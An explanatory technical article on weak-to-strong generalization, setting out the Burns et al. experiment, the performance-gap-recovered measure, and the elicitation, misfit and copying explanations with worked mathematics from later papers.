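# Why strong AI models outperform the weaker supervisors that train them: elicited knowledge, misfit and copied errors

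## The experiment and the puzzle it poses

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model is trained on a less capable model's answers and becomes more accurate than that model. The name comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper about a problem that nobody can yet study directly. Developers currently have people compare a model's answers, then train the model towards the ones they prefer. That works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a future model writes a million lines of code that no reviewer can follow, people will be the weaker supervisors. The OpenAI team therefore used a small model in place of the human reviewer and a large model in place of the future system, trained the large model on the small one's answers, and measured its performance.

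### Pretraining, finetuning and labels

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train it on varied text, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts at billions or trillions of examples. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage and has learned a good deal of grammar, chemistry, law and chess, but which developers have not yet adapted to a particular job.

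Finetuning is a second, much shorter round of training on a dataset for one task. Each item in the dataset pairs an input with a label, which is the answer the model is trained to give. For a science quiz, the input might be a question with a proposed answer, and the label would be 1 for right or 0 for wrong. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to bring its output closer to the label, without checking whether the label is correct.

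The labels used to train a model usually come from someone or something better informed than the model. In distillation, for instance, developers train a small student on the outputs of a larger teacher, and the student unsurprisingly improves. In weak-to-strong training, the weaker model supplies the labels for the stronger one. Researchers had seen students outperform their teachers before 2023, but in the closest earlier cases that Burns and colleagues discuss, the student also had access to correct labels. In their own experiment, the student has only the weak model's answers and what it learned in pretraining.

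### Three models and one ratio

The experiment has three steps.

1. **Train the weak supervisor.** The experimenters finetune a small pretrained model on correct labels from one part of a dataset. They then run it on a separate part and keep its predictions, some of them wrong. These predictions are the weak labels.
2. **Train the strong student.** They finetune a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels alone.
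3. **Measure the strong ceiling.** They finetune a second copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it can do with good supervision.

All three models then take the same test, which the experimenters grade against the correct answers. From the three scores Burns and colleagues compute the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

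Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student scores 75%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 30 points, and the student has closed 15 of them, so PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

A PGR of 0.5 can also reflect a gain of only two points, if the supervisor scores 86%, the student 88% and the ceiling is 90%. A one-point error in measuring the student then changes PGR by 0.25, compared with about 0.03 in the first example. The ceiling is also hard to interpret. Burns and colleagues informally describe it as everything the strong model knows, but finetuning on correct labels can also teach a model new things, so the ceiling may include knowledge the model did not have before.

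An obvious objection to the third step is that nobody will have correct labels for tasks that people cannot judge. Burns and colleagues accept this. They use correct labels for measurement, and they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods.

### What the students scored

The OpenAI team used base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a model comparable to GPT-2, which was not itself in the series. The results that matter most here come from naive finetuning, the team's term for ordinary training on the weak labels with no correction for their errors.

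On 22 language classification tasks, covering topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, where the model must give the best next move, students recovered close to 0% with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On ChatGPT reward modelling, where the model must predict which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%.

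The gain was almost always positive but seldom complete, and its size depended heavily on the task. An explanation has to cover all three findings. Burns and colleagues did not claim to have one. They list the contrast between the language tasks and reward modelling among their open questions, and say it is not obvious why the gain should happen at all.

These results are from 2023, on models that are now long outdated. More recent work with the same measure suggests that the basic pattern is not limited to one model family. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, supervise a stronger one, Qwen3-4B-Base, on chat preferences, mathematics and code. Most of their standard methods reached a PGR of around 0.2. The best PGR on chat preferences was 0.23, after seven days of tuning by hand.

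The same project then set nine AI agents to search for better training methods, and within five days they reached 0.97 on chat preferences. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but brought no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. The 0.97 doesn't measure the original effect, because several of the winning methods discard or reweight suspicious labels, or draw directly on the strong model's internal representations. They show that a better procedure could recover far more of the gap on that dataset, but they don't solve the puzzle of why a student gains anything when it is simply trained to fit the weak labels.

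### Why the student should not have gained

Consider what finetuning asks of the student on a yes/no question. The weak label is a probability, say *q*, that the answer is yes. The student gives its own probability *p*, and training tries to reduce the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly *p* fits *q*:

loss = −[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)]

For any fixed *q*, the loss is lowest when *p* = *q*, that is, when the student repeats the supervisor exactly, so the objective penalises the student for correcting the supervisor's mistakes. If the true answer is "no" but the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, a student that repeats the mistake has a loss of about 0.50 (with natural logarithms), while a student that gives "no" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of about 1.33.

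With unlimited data, then, a sufficiently flexible student should become a perfect copy of its supervisor, with a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues make this argument, and they did see some students' accuracy fall during training. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, says one might naively expect the student to imitate all its supervisor's errors. Nearly three years later, theoretical papers still open with this puzzle. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls the finding counterintuitive because the student is explicitly trained to fit the weak labels, yet does not merely imitate them.

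In the worked example, the supervisor answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the student answers 75 correctly. The student must therefore disagree with the supervisor, and be right, on at least 15 questions. For each question that the supervisor gets right and the student gets wrong, the student must correct one more of the supervisor's errors.

### Random mistakes and systematic mistakes

One simple explanation is that the mistakes in the labels cancel out, which does sometimes happen. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), trained image classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Test accuracy was still above 90%.

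Simple arithmetic helps explain this. If 100 random labels are spread over ten digits, each digit receives about ten, and the one correct label brings the true digit to about eleven. This small lead consistently favors the true digit throughout the dataset, and a network that cannot predict which images carry a random label does best by choosing the most common answer. The network needs enough data for the lead to show, and Rolnick and colleagues found that the required dataset grows with the amount of noise.

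Unlike random errors, a weak model's mistakes tend to follow patterns that a student can learn. Suppose two supervisors each label 1,000 questions and get 600 right. The first makes its 400 mistakes at random. In any large group of similar questions, about 60% of its labels are correct, so a student that learns the majority answer for each group can be right nearly everywhere. The second supervisor is always right about short passages and always wrong about long ones. Every label it gives a long passage is wrong, so more data of the same kind only reinforces the error. The rule that best fits these labels is the supervisor's own, and a student that learns it scores 60%.

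Both supervisors are equally accurate, but one trains a far better student. The difference depends on whether a supervisor's mistakes are *simulable*, meaning that they follow a pattern the student can learn to predict.

Real supervisors presumably fall somewhere between the two, but there are good reasons to expect their errors to be heavily patterned. Difficult or ambiguous items are more likely to be mislabeled than easy ones, and *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) treats this as the more realistic kind of label error. Burns and colleagues say the same of their own weak labels and consider such errors much harder to deal with than uniform noise. Averaging may account for part of the gain, but it can't explain why a student doesn't copy supervisor mistakes that it could have learned to predict.

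### Three explanations

**Elicitation.** The student already has most of the knowledge the task requires, and the weak labels only need to bring it out. The student can identify the task even from labels with many errors, and then perform it using what it learned in pretraining.

In the **misfit** explanation, the student outperforms its supervisor because it cannot fit some of the supervisor's mistakes and so does not learn them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved a version of this for predicting numerical values in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, under assumptions about what the student can represent. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extended the argument to classification.

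**Copying.** On this account, the student learns to predict what the supervisor would say, as its training objective trains it to do, and outperforms the supervisor only because it has not yet fully learned to imitate it. More weak labels, longer training or a supervisor whose mistakes are easier to learn should therefore shrink the gain.

These explanations can be combined, and most researchers in the area accept some mixture of them. Pretraining might make the true concept easy for the student to express and the supervisor's peculiar mistakes hard to express, in which case elicited knowledge would be the reason for the misfit. Charikar and colleagues suggest something close to this in a footnote, which describes the weak models that leave the largest misfit as the ones that best elicit what the strong model knows. Misfit and copying are also compatible. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and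 Cai (2026) summarise the existing theory as saying that a student inherits the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. Researchers still disagree about which of the three explains most of the results, and under what conditions.

### Harder tasks and novel tasks

The answer matters most where the supervisor can help least, either because the task is harder or because it is novel. A *harder* task consists of difficult instances of a concept that appeared in the student's pretraining data, such as complicated questions in school physics. A *novel* task is one whose concept, or whose correct answers, did not appear in that data. Sorting documents by a rule that an office made up last week is novel, though it may be very easy.

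In its announcement, OpenAI claimed success on hard problems where the small model failed, but this leaves open whether the method works on novel tasks. Burns and colleagues thought it highly likely that simple science questions like those in one of their test sets had appeared in the pretraining data in some form, and they warned that such "pretraining leakage" could make their results too optimistic.

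Chess is a less clear case. The pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher, so the models had seen many competent moves. But solving a chess puzzle requires finding the best move, and game records show only the moves players made.

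## First explanation: the labels bring out what the student already knows

A model that can write complicated code should already have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked for. If it does, the labels don't have to teach it the difference between good and bad code. They only have to show which of the many distinctions it can already draw is the relevant one. Burns and colleagues give this argument in their introduction, and it is why they hope a student could solve problems for which its supervisor's labels are incomplete or wrong. "Knows" here means only that the model contains information about the right answer that a prompt, a small added classifier or a short round of finetuning can extract.

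Poor labels might be enough because picking the right concept from a list takes far less information than building it from nothing. Suppose the student can already draw 1,000 unrelated yes/no distinctions, each of which splits the inputs in half, and one of them is the intended one. A supervisor labels 2,000 inputs and gets 60% right. The intended distinction then matches about 1,200 of the labels. Each of the others matches about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 22, so it is very unlikely that any of the 999 reaches 1,100.

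However, the supervisor's own rule matches all 2,000 labels, so the elicitation argument must also assume that the true concept is easier for the student to reach than the supervisor's flawed version of it. Burns and colleagues use the word "salience" for this in the OpenAI paper. They expect the desired concept to be natural to the student, so that bringing it out should not require changing the model much.

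### How strong is the claim?

People who say that weak labels "elicit" knowledge may mean different things. The strongest version is that training adds no new ability, so the right prompt could have made the student do the same things before training. A more moderate version is that training on the labels selects and weights features that the model learned in pretraining, and the resulting classifier may be better than any that a prompt could have produced. The most cautious version is only that a student without pretraining would not gain.

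Evidence for the cautious version does not support the others. Pretraining might be necessary because it gives the student the right concept, or because it makes the supervisor's mistakes hard for the student to fit, which is the misfit explanation.

### What a prompt can get out

If the student can already do the task, it should be able to answer correctly without finetuning. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven of their language tasks, using two prompting methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. In zero-shot prompting, they gave the model a short description of the task followed by the question. For the science quiz, they told it to respond with 1 if the proposed answer was correct and 0 otherwise. In five-shot prompting, they added five examples with correct labels.

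Both did poorly at most model sizes. But accuracy rose steeply with size, and for the largest models five-shot prompting rivalled finetuning on correct labels on many of the tasks. Five examples cannot teach a model much science, so nearly all of that competence must have come from pretraining. This is the best evidence that training adds no new ability, but it covers only the largest models. Smaller students also outperformed their supervisors, even though prompting got little out of them, so finetuning did something for those students that this kind of prompt could not.

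Burns and colleagues then put the weak supervisor's labels into the five-shot prompt. Students were less accurate than with correct labels, and better supervisors led to higher accuracy. For the largest students, five weakly labelled examples worked about as well as ordinary finetuning on the weak labels, and sometimes better. If those students had been learning the task from the labels, finetuning on the full dataset should have had a clearer advantage over five examples. Finetuning still generally did better than prompting when they added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions.

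The chess results are less encouraging. Zero-shot prompting was a strong baseline for predicting the best move, and some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without finetuning. In those cases, the weak labels suppressed part of what the model already knew. PGR does not show this because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with the same model before finetuning, so a student can have a positive PGR even if finetuning made it worse.

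Pretraining leakage may also inflate the prompting results. Burns and colleagues conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, because prompting should work especially well on text that the model already assigns a high probability.

### What a probe can read

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes a text. To build a linear probe, researchers freeze the model, record its activations, and train a logistic regression on them. Logistic regression just turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability, so the probe can detect a concept only if that concept already lies more or less along a single direction in the activations.

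Burns and colleagues trained such probes on the final layer of activations and averaged the results over a subset of their language tasks. A probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy. Finetuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%, so much of the solution, but not all of it, was linearly readable before any finetuning. They then finetuned the model on the weak labels, froze it, and trained a new probe on correct labels. This probe reached 78%, which closes 60% of the gap between the original probe and full finetuning. It was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly finetuned student's own answers.

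This result would be odd if the student were simply becoming a copy of its supervisor. A plausible explanation is that finetuning changes the activations so that the output layer can read the weak labels from them more easily. Because most of those labels are correct, many of these changes would also help separate true yeses from true noes. Training would also build in some of the supervisor's mistakes, and the output layer, trained only on weak labels, would mix these with the true concept. A new probe trained on correct labels could weight the two differently and so identify the true concept more clearly than before finetuning. Burns and colleagues cite a similar finding by Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), whose models, trained on biased labels, gave very biased outputs while representing the desired concept well. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) also reports that finetuning on weak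 labels makes the true concepts easier to separate linearly.

The labels may not account for the whole six-point gain. Finetuning also exposes the model to the task's inputs, and exposure to relevant text without any preference labels improved reward modelling results. Training on shuffled labels would show how much of the gain comes from exposure alone. Also, no one could obtain the 78% score in practice without correct labels for the probe.

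A simpler experiment gives stronger evidence that the labels select from what the student already knows. Burns and colleagues froze both supervisor and student and trained only a new linear output layer on each. The students still outperformed their supervisors, in much the same pattern as with full finetuning, though their accuracy was lower. A linear layer on frozen activations can only weight existing features, so in this setting the labels can only select. The remaining question is why the weights they select make the student more accurate than its supervisor.

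Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give an example simple enough to work by hand. Let the correct answer be a number *y*, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor has one useful feature, a noisy version of the answer:

*q* = √η · *y* + √(1 − η) · ζ

Here ζ is independent noise with the same variance as *y*, and η, between 0 and 1, sets the share of signal. The supervisor is trained on correct labels and learns to predict √η · *q*, which equals η*y* + √(η(1 − η)) · ζ. Its mean squared error is 1 − η.

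The student has a feature equal to *y* itself and many features of pure noise, which let it fit the training labels almost exactly but have almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs. It is trained only on the supervisor's predictions, never on correct labels. Because ζ is unrelated to *y*, the student's best prediction from the feature *y* is η*y*, which has an error of (1 − η)². With η = 0.6, the supervisor's error is 0.40 and the student's is 0.16.

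The student's predictions are too close to zero, like the supervisor's, but they don't contain the supervisor's noise. The supervisor would correctly predict whether *y* is positive about 78% of the time, and the student would do so essentially always. But this result depends on what else the student can represent. If it had ζ as a second feature, it would reproduce the supervisor exactly, with an error of 0.40. To outperform the supervisor, the student had to lack the wrong concept as well as have the right one.

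### When the student knows the region but not the direction

The student in that example starts with the right feature ready-made. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student that has only narrowed the search. They treat a prompt and a reply together as a point *x* in a space of *d* dimensions. The reward, a number for how good the reply is, is a sum over *K* tasks:

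reward(*x*) = *r*₁(θ₁ · *x*) + *r*₂(θ₂ · *x*) + … + *r*ₖ(θₖ · *x*)

Each θ is a direction of length one, and θ · *x* measures how far *x* lies along it. For example, if one task is avoiding harm, its contribution to the reward depends only on how far the reply lies along that task's direction.

The proof assumes that pretraining has given the student, for each task, a subspace *V* of *s* dimensions that contains θ, with *s* much smaller than *d*, but not θ itself. In the accompanying simulation, *d* is 1,024 and *s* is 128, so pretraining has ruled out seven eighths of the dimensions. The supervisor is a small network specialised in one task, and its neurons already point almost exactly along that task's θ.

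Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. The student draws an input from its own distribution, which lies almost entirely within *V*.
2. The supervisor scores the input. The algorithm clips the score *z* to a narrow range and replaces it with *z* · exp(*z*).
3. Each neuron in the student's first layer takes one gradient step, and the algorithm rescales its weights to length one.

The quantity to follow is the overlap between a neuron's weights *w* and the target direction, *a* = θ · *w*. It is 0 when the two are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. A random direction within *V* typically has an overlap of about 1/√*s*, which is 0.09 for *s* = 128, compared with about 0.03 for a random direction in the full space. Provided the target function is symmetric about zero, the transformation in the second step makes the overlap of suitable neurons grow by a roughly constant factor each time:

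new *a* ≈ (1 + *c* × step size) × old *a*, for some constant *c* > 0

The overlap therefore grows in proportion to its current size. If the label were the untransformed target, growth would instead be proportional to *a* raised to the power *p* − 1, where *p* is greater than 2 and measures how well hidden the signal is. With *p* = 4 and *a* = 0.09, that factor is about 0.0007, so the search barely starts.

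The steps have to be small, because an occasional input from outside *V* can knock a neuron off the subspace. Awano and Suzuki prove that steps of size around 1/*s*^(3/2) are safe, and that about *s*^(3/2) of them align a constant fraction of the target neurons with θ, up to logarithmic factors. Each step uses one new input, so training needs roughly *s*^(3/2) weak labels, or about 1,450 for *s* = 128, ignoring constants. The size of the full space affects this number only through the logarithmic factors. In the simulation, the suitable neurons reached an overlap of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps.

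So weak labels can efficiently turn a rough region of the student's knowledge into a precise feature. This supports the selection version of elicitation, but it does not prove that the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor, and the theorem does not imply a positive PGR on the target task. The target error in the theorem cannot go below the largest of three quantities: the supervisor's misalignment with θ, the error in the supervisor's outputs, and the share of inputs from outside *V*. When Awano and Suzuki write that the student surpasses the supervisor, they mean that it learns the target direction while keeping its features for other tasks, which the specialised supervisor never had.

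The theorem also requires a fairly good supervisor. All three of those quantities must be no larger than about 1/√*s*, which for *s* = 128 means that the supervisor's neurons overlap with the target by roughly 0.91 or more. This supervisor is weak in that it is small and narrow. It is not clear that the theorem covers a supervisor that is weak because it is often wrong, such as a model that gets 60% of yes/no questions right.

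It is debatable whether this counts as elicitation, since the student lacked the direction and learned it from the supervisor through the labels. Pretraining made the direction easier to learn because the student had to search only *s* dimensions instead of *d*. "Teaching with a head start" would describe the process about as well, and that description is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that training adds nothing new.

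The remaining assumptions also limit how far the result applies to Burns and colleagues' experiment. They used fixed datasets, whereas this student chooses its own inputs. The proof covers the first layer of a two-layer network, so it concerns features, not the accuracy of predictions. The student keeps its features for other tasks only if those tasks occupy more neurons than the target task, count for less in the reward, or both. Awano and Suzuki also report that standard finetuning on direct labels for the target task damages the student's other features, and that the student had not finished learning after 20 million steps. But this finetuning draws inputs from the whole space and omits the transformation, so the comparison does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones.

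### Does salience explain anything?

An explanation based on salience can be criticised as circular. Students recovered more of the gap on language tasks than on reward modelling. Attributing this to language concepts being more salient only restates the result if the greater recovery is the only evidence that they are more salient. The criticism is fair, since Burns and colleagues list a good definition of salience among their open questions.

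In principle, measuring salience before the weak training starts would answer this objection, either by prompting or by probing the base model. The 78% probe does not count because it comes after the weak training. But the prompting and probing results are averages across tasks, so they do not show that the tasks with the best probe accuracy have the highest PGR. Prompting and weak-to-strong accuracy both improve as models get larger, but this is weak evidence of a link between them because nearly everything else about a model improves too.

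Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a proper test in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. As students, they used 154 checkpoints (versions saved at different points in pretraining) of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Each student's supervisor was a model of about one billion parameters from the same family, and the datasets consisted of harmless and helpful replies. The earliest students, such as those from the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, did not beat their supervisor. Later ones did, and the improvement eventually levelled off.

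Linear probe accuracy tracked this rise closely. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, it accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy (*R*² ≈ 0.90) and predicted that accuracy better than the model's pretraining loss did. Probe and student accuracy both tend to rise as pretraining goes on, so they could be correlated for that reason alone. Comparing probe accuracy with the loss, a simple measure of pretraining progress, helps check for this.

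Unfortunately, the correlation is between two similar measurements. Yao and colleagues' students were linear output layers on frozen models. A linear probe is the same kind of classifier on the same model, trained on correct labels rather than weak ones, so its accuracy is nearly the same measure as the strong ceiling. The correlation shows that students do better when their ceiling is higher, but not why a student recovers a particular share of the gap, which salience was supposed to explain.

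The frozen design also makes it unsurprising that pretraining was necessary, since the student can only reweight existing features and must get them from pretraining. Yao and colleagues' theorem that unpretrained students fail has a similar limitation, because under its assumptions a randomly initialised student fails even with correct labels. They accept that students can gain without pretraining in some other theoretical settings, and limit their claim to language models.

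Xue and colleagues' measure avoids this circularity better because it uses no task labels. They use the two models' activations to estimate the overlap between the patterns of answers the weak model cannot express and those the strong model can. A larger overlap should let the student absorb more of the supervisor's errors. They held the student fixed, varied the supervisor, and found that the measure correlated strongly with the student's error. The tests covered 150 small supervisors on molecular properties and a total of 52 language models on language tasks, including a set-up with full finetuning.

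Xue and colleagues' measure predicts how much of the supervisor's error the student can pick up, which depends on what the student cannot fit as well as on what it knows. It does not measure how salient a concept is. It depends on the two models and the inputs, so two different questions about the same texts would receive the same score, even if the student found one obvious and the other obscure. To answer the charge against salience, someone would have to use the same student, hold the supervisor's accuracy fixed, vary the concept, and predict PGR from a probe or prompt applied beforehand.

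## Second explanation: the student gains by failing to fit the supervisor's mistakes

In the worked example from Xue and colleagues, the supervisor's error was 0.40 and the student's was 0.16, because the student had no feature for the supervisor's noise. The mean squared difference between the two models' predictions on new inputs was 0.24, exactly the reduction in error. Charikar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit, the disagreement that remains between them after training.

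### The inequality and its proof

The theorem concerns tasks where the answer is a number, such as how well a molecule dissolves. For an input *x*, let *t*(*x*) be the correct answer, *w*(*x*) the supervisor's answer and *s*(*x*) the finetuned student's answer. Write *d*(*f*, *g*) for the average of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² over all inputs. Then *d*(*w*, *t*) is the supervisor's error, *d*(*s*, *t*) is the student's error, and *d*(*s*, *w*) is the misfit. The result is:

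*d*(*s*, *t*) ≤ *d*(*w*, *t*) − *d*(*s*, *w*)

Let *V* be the set of all functions the student could learn by finetuning. The theorem requires *V* to be convex, meaning any weighted average of two functions in *V* is also in *V*. This holds if finetuning trains only a linear output layer on a frozen model, because the average of two weighted sums is another weighted sum. The theorem also requires the correct function *t* to be in *V*, a condition called realizability. Finally, training must find the function in *V* closest to the supervisor's, as it would with unlimited weak labels and a perfect optimiser. The theorem allows the supervisor's mistakes to take any form.

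To prove the inequality, start by expanding the square. With E for the average over inputs,

*d*(*w*, *t*) = *d*(*s*, *t*) + *d*(*s*, *w*) + 2 · E[(*t* − *s*)(*s* − *w*)]

so the inequality holds as long as the last term is not negative. Now move the student a small fraction λ of the way from *s* towards *t*. Both ends of that path are in *V*, so by convexity the new function is too. Its distance from the supervisor is

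*d*(*s*, *w*) + 2λ · E[(*t* − *s*)(*s* − *w*)] + λ² · *d*(*s*, *t*)

This cannot be less than *d*(*s*, *w*), because *s* is the function in *V* closest to *w*. Subtracting *d*(*s*, *w*) and dividing by λ leaves 2 · E[(*t* − *s*)(*s* − *w*)] + λ · *d*(*s*, *t*) ≥ 0. If the first term were negative, the inequality would fail for small enough λ, so the first term must be zero or more.

This is Pythagoras' theorem in a space of functions. The supervisor lies outside *V*, the student is the point in *V* nearest to it, and the angle at the student between the supervisor and the target is at least 90 degrees. If *V* consists of all weighted sums of some fixed features, it has no edges, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

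### Two supervisors for the same student

Let *u* and *v* be two uncorrelated features, each with a mean square of 1. The correct answer is *u*. The student can output any multiple of *u*, but it has no access to *v*.

Suppose the supervisor outputs 0.8*u* + 0.6*v*. It understates *u* by 0.2 and adds 0.6*v* that should not be there, so its error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. A student trained on these labels can get no closer to them than 0.8*u*. The misfit is then 0.6² = 0.36, and the student's error is 0.2² = 0.04, a tenth of the supervisor's.

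Now suppose the supervisor outputs 0.4*u*. Its error is 0.6² = 0.36, slightly better than before. But the student can express 0.4*u*, so it copies the supervisor exactly. The misfit is 0 and the student's error is also 0.36, so there is no gain.

The more accurate supervisor trains a student with nine times the error of the other student, because that supervisor's mistake lies along *u*, where the student can reproduce it. The more successful student also copies the part of its supervisor's mistake that it can express, so it ends up at 0.8*u* instead of *u*.

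Convexity matters because without it the student can do worse than the supervisor, even when the correct answer is available to it. Suppose the correct answer is *u*, the student can choose only between 0.3*u* and *u*, and the supervisor outputs 0.6*u*. The student would choose 0.3*u* because it is closer to the supervisor's output, and its error would be 0.49 compared with the supervisor's 0.16.

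### How closely gain follows misfit

Charikar and colleagues first tested the inequality on artificial data. A random five-layer network turned each input into 16 features, and each task was a random weighted sum of those features. The supervisor was a two-layer network and the student had eight layers. Both learned their own features from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each. They then froze these features and drew 100 new tasks. For each task, they trained the supervisor's output layer on correct labels and the student's output layer on the supervisor's labels. In a second version, they gave the student the true features, which guarantees realizability.

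In both versions the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit, which reached about 0.35 in the realizable one. With the true features, this equality follows from the proof because the student could output any weighted sum of them. That version mainly shows that training on 2,000 weak labels with ordinary gradient descent comes close enough to the ideal case in the proof. The version with learned features is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that the student could express the new tasks.

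In a test on real data, the student was MolBERT, a transformer pretrained on molecules, and the supervisors were much smaller transformers pretrained for only two passes instead of 100. Charikar and colleagues conclude that misfit accurately characterises the gain here too, but their tables show a looser relationship. If the inequality held exactly, the student's error would be at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. On average, it exceeded this limit for all eight supervisors on all three datasets. On lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat), the excess was modest, between 0.04 and 0.17 for student errors a little over 1. On solubility, the limit was negative for four supervisors, whose students had errors between 1.4 and 1.7.

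A second theorem in the same paper allows for this. If the best function available to the student has an error of ε, and the student trains on *n* weak labels, the bound loosens by terms proportional to √ε and 1/*n*^(1/4). Both terms shrink slowly. An ε of 0.01 adds a term proportional to 0.1, and halving the second term takes 16 times as many labels. The bound can therefore be too loose to guarantee any gain even when the student can represent the target almost exactly.

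The difference between supervisor error and misfit was still useful for ranking students. Choosing the student with the lowest difference identified the best one for lipophilicity and solubility. On the remaining dataset, it selected a student with an error of 5.00, while the best student had an error of 3.84. Charikar and colleagues report largely the same trend on essay scores and French reviews, with students of at most 335 million parameters.

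### From squared error to classification

Most of Burns and colleagues' tasks ask for a yes or a no, and their training loss was cross-entropy. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju carry the argument over by replacing squared distance with a Bregman divergence. Take a strictly convex function ψ, draw its tangent at *y*, and measure how far the function lies above that tangent at *x*:

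*D*(*x*, *y*) = ψ(*x*) − ψ(*y*) − ψ′(*y*) · (*x* − *y*)

For ψ(*x*) = *x*², this is just (*x* − *y*)². For ψ(*p*) = *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), it is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence between two probabilities of "yes":

KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This differs from cross-entropy only by a term that does not depend on *q*. The Pythagorean inequality holds for every Bregman divergence, so if *t*, *w* and *s* are now probabilities, and the other conditions hold,

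average KL(*t*, *s*) ≤ average KL(*t*, *w*) − average KL(*s*, *w*)

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the student comes first in the misfit term. The theorem therefore applies to a student that minimises KL(*s*, *w*), whereas ordinary finetuning minimises KL(*w*, *s*). If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.99, the ordinary loss is 1.61 and the reversed loss is 0.64. The reversed loss penalises the student less for being confident where its supervisor is unsure.

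Standard classifiers also fail the convexity requirement. They put a weighted sum of features through an S-shaped logistic curve, and the average of two such curves is not usually another one. Mulgund and Pabbaraju get around this by letting the student output a weighted average of *k* logistic layers. They prove the inequality up to an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*, provided the layers avoid extreme probabilities. Their experiments used *k* = 100.

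In those experiments, GPT-2 supervised three larger versions of GPT-2 on four language datasets, and AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised two newer vision models. On the language datasets, every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor, and larger students had more misfit and less loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, which contradicts the inequality. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute this to the realizability assumption, since even students trained on correct labels kept a substantial loss. When they replaced the correct answers with the predictions of the best available student, gain and misfit matched much better. This supports their explanation, but the models are then scored on how closely they match another model rather than on whether they are right.

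They also point out that the theorem guarantees nothing about accuracy. Suppose 60% of the answers in a dataset are "yes", and a supervisor always gives "yes" a probability of 0.99. Its average cross-entropy is about 1.85, while that of a student that always gives 0.6 is about 0.67. But both models answer "yes" to everything and are right 60% of the time, so the PGR is zero.

### Dropping convexity

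Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) assume neither convexity nor realizability in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. For squared error, their argument uses the same expansion as before, but they limit how negative the last term can be instead of proving that it cannot be negative.

To do this, they treat the supervisor as one of many that training could have produced from different data or random starting points. Given a finished student *s*, let *m*(*x*) be the average answer of all the supervisors that might have trained it, weighted by how probable each one is. They call *m* the posterior mean teacher. Averaged over supervisors and students,

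student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit + 2 · √(student error) · √*d*(*s*, *m*)

If the student matches *m* on every input, the last term is zero and the gain equals the full misfit. The student improves because averaging cancels the mistakes that vary from one supervisor to another, but it keeps every mistake they all share. If training always produced the same supervisor, *m* would be that supervisor, and a student that matched it would copy it exactly. So this version of the theory explains gains over accidental errors well, but it does little to explain gains over the patterned errors that make weak-to-strong generalization puzzling.

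Xu and colleagues' worked example has the same limitation. The supervisor is a linear function of *d* inputs, and its weights vary randomly around a fixed average with variance *B*. The student is very wide and is trained on *n* weak labels, with *n* smaller than *d*. As all the dimensions grow, the extra term goes to zero and the misfit approaches *B*(1 − *n*/*d*). With *B* = 1 and one label for every four input dimensions, the student's error is 0.75 lower than the supervisor's. But the average weights have a bounded length while the random part keeps growing with *d*, so in the limit nearly all of the supervisor's output is noise. The student gains because it reproduces only a quarter of that noise. As *n* approaches *d*, it reproduces nearly all of the noise and the gain disappears.

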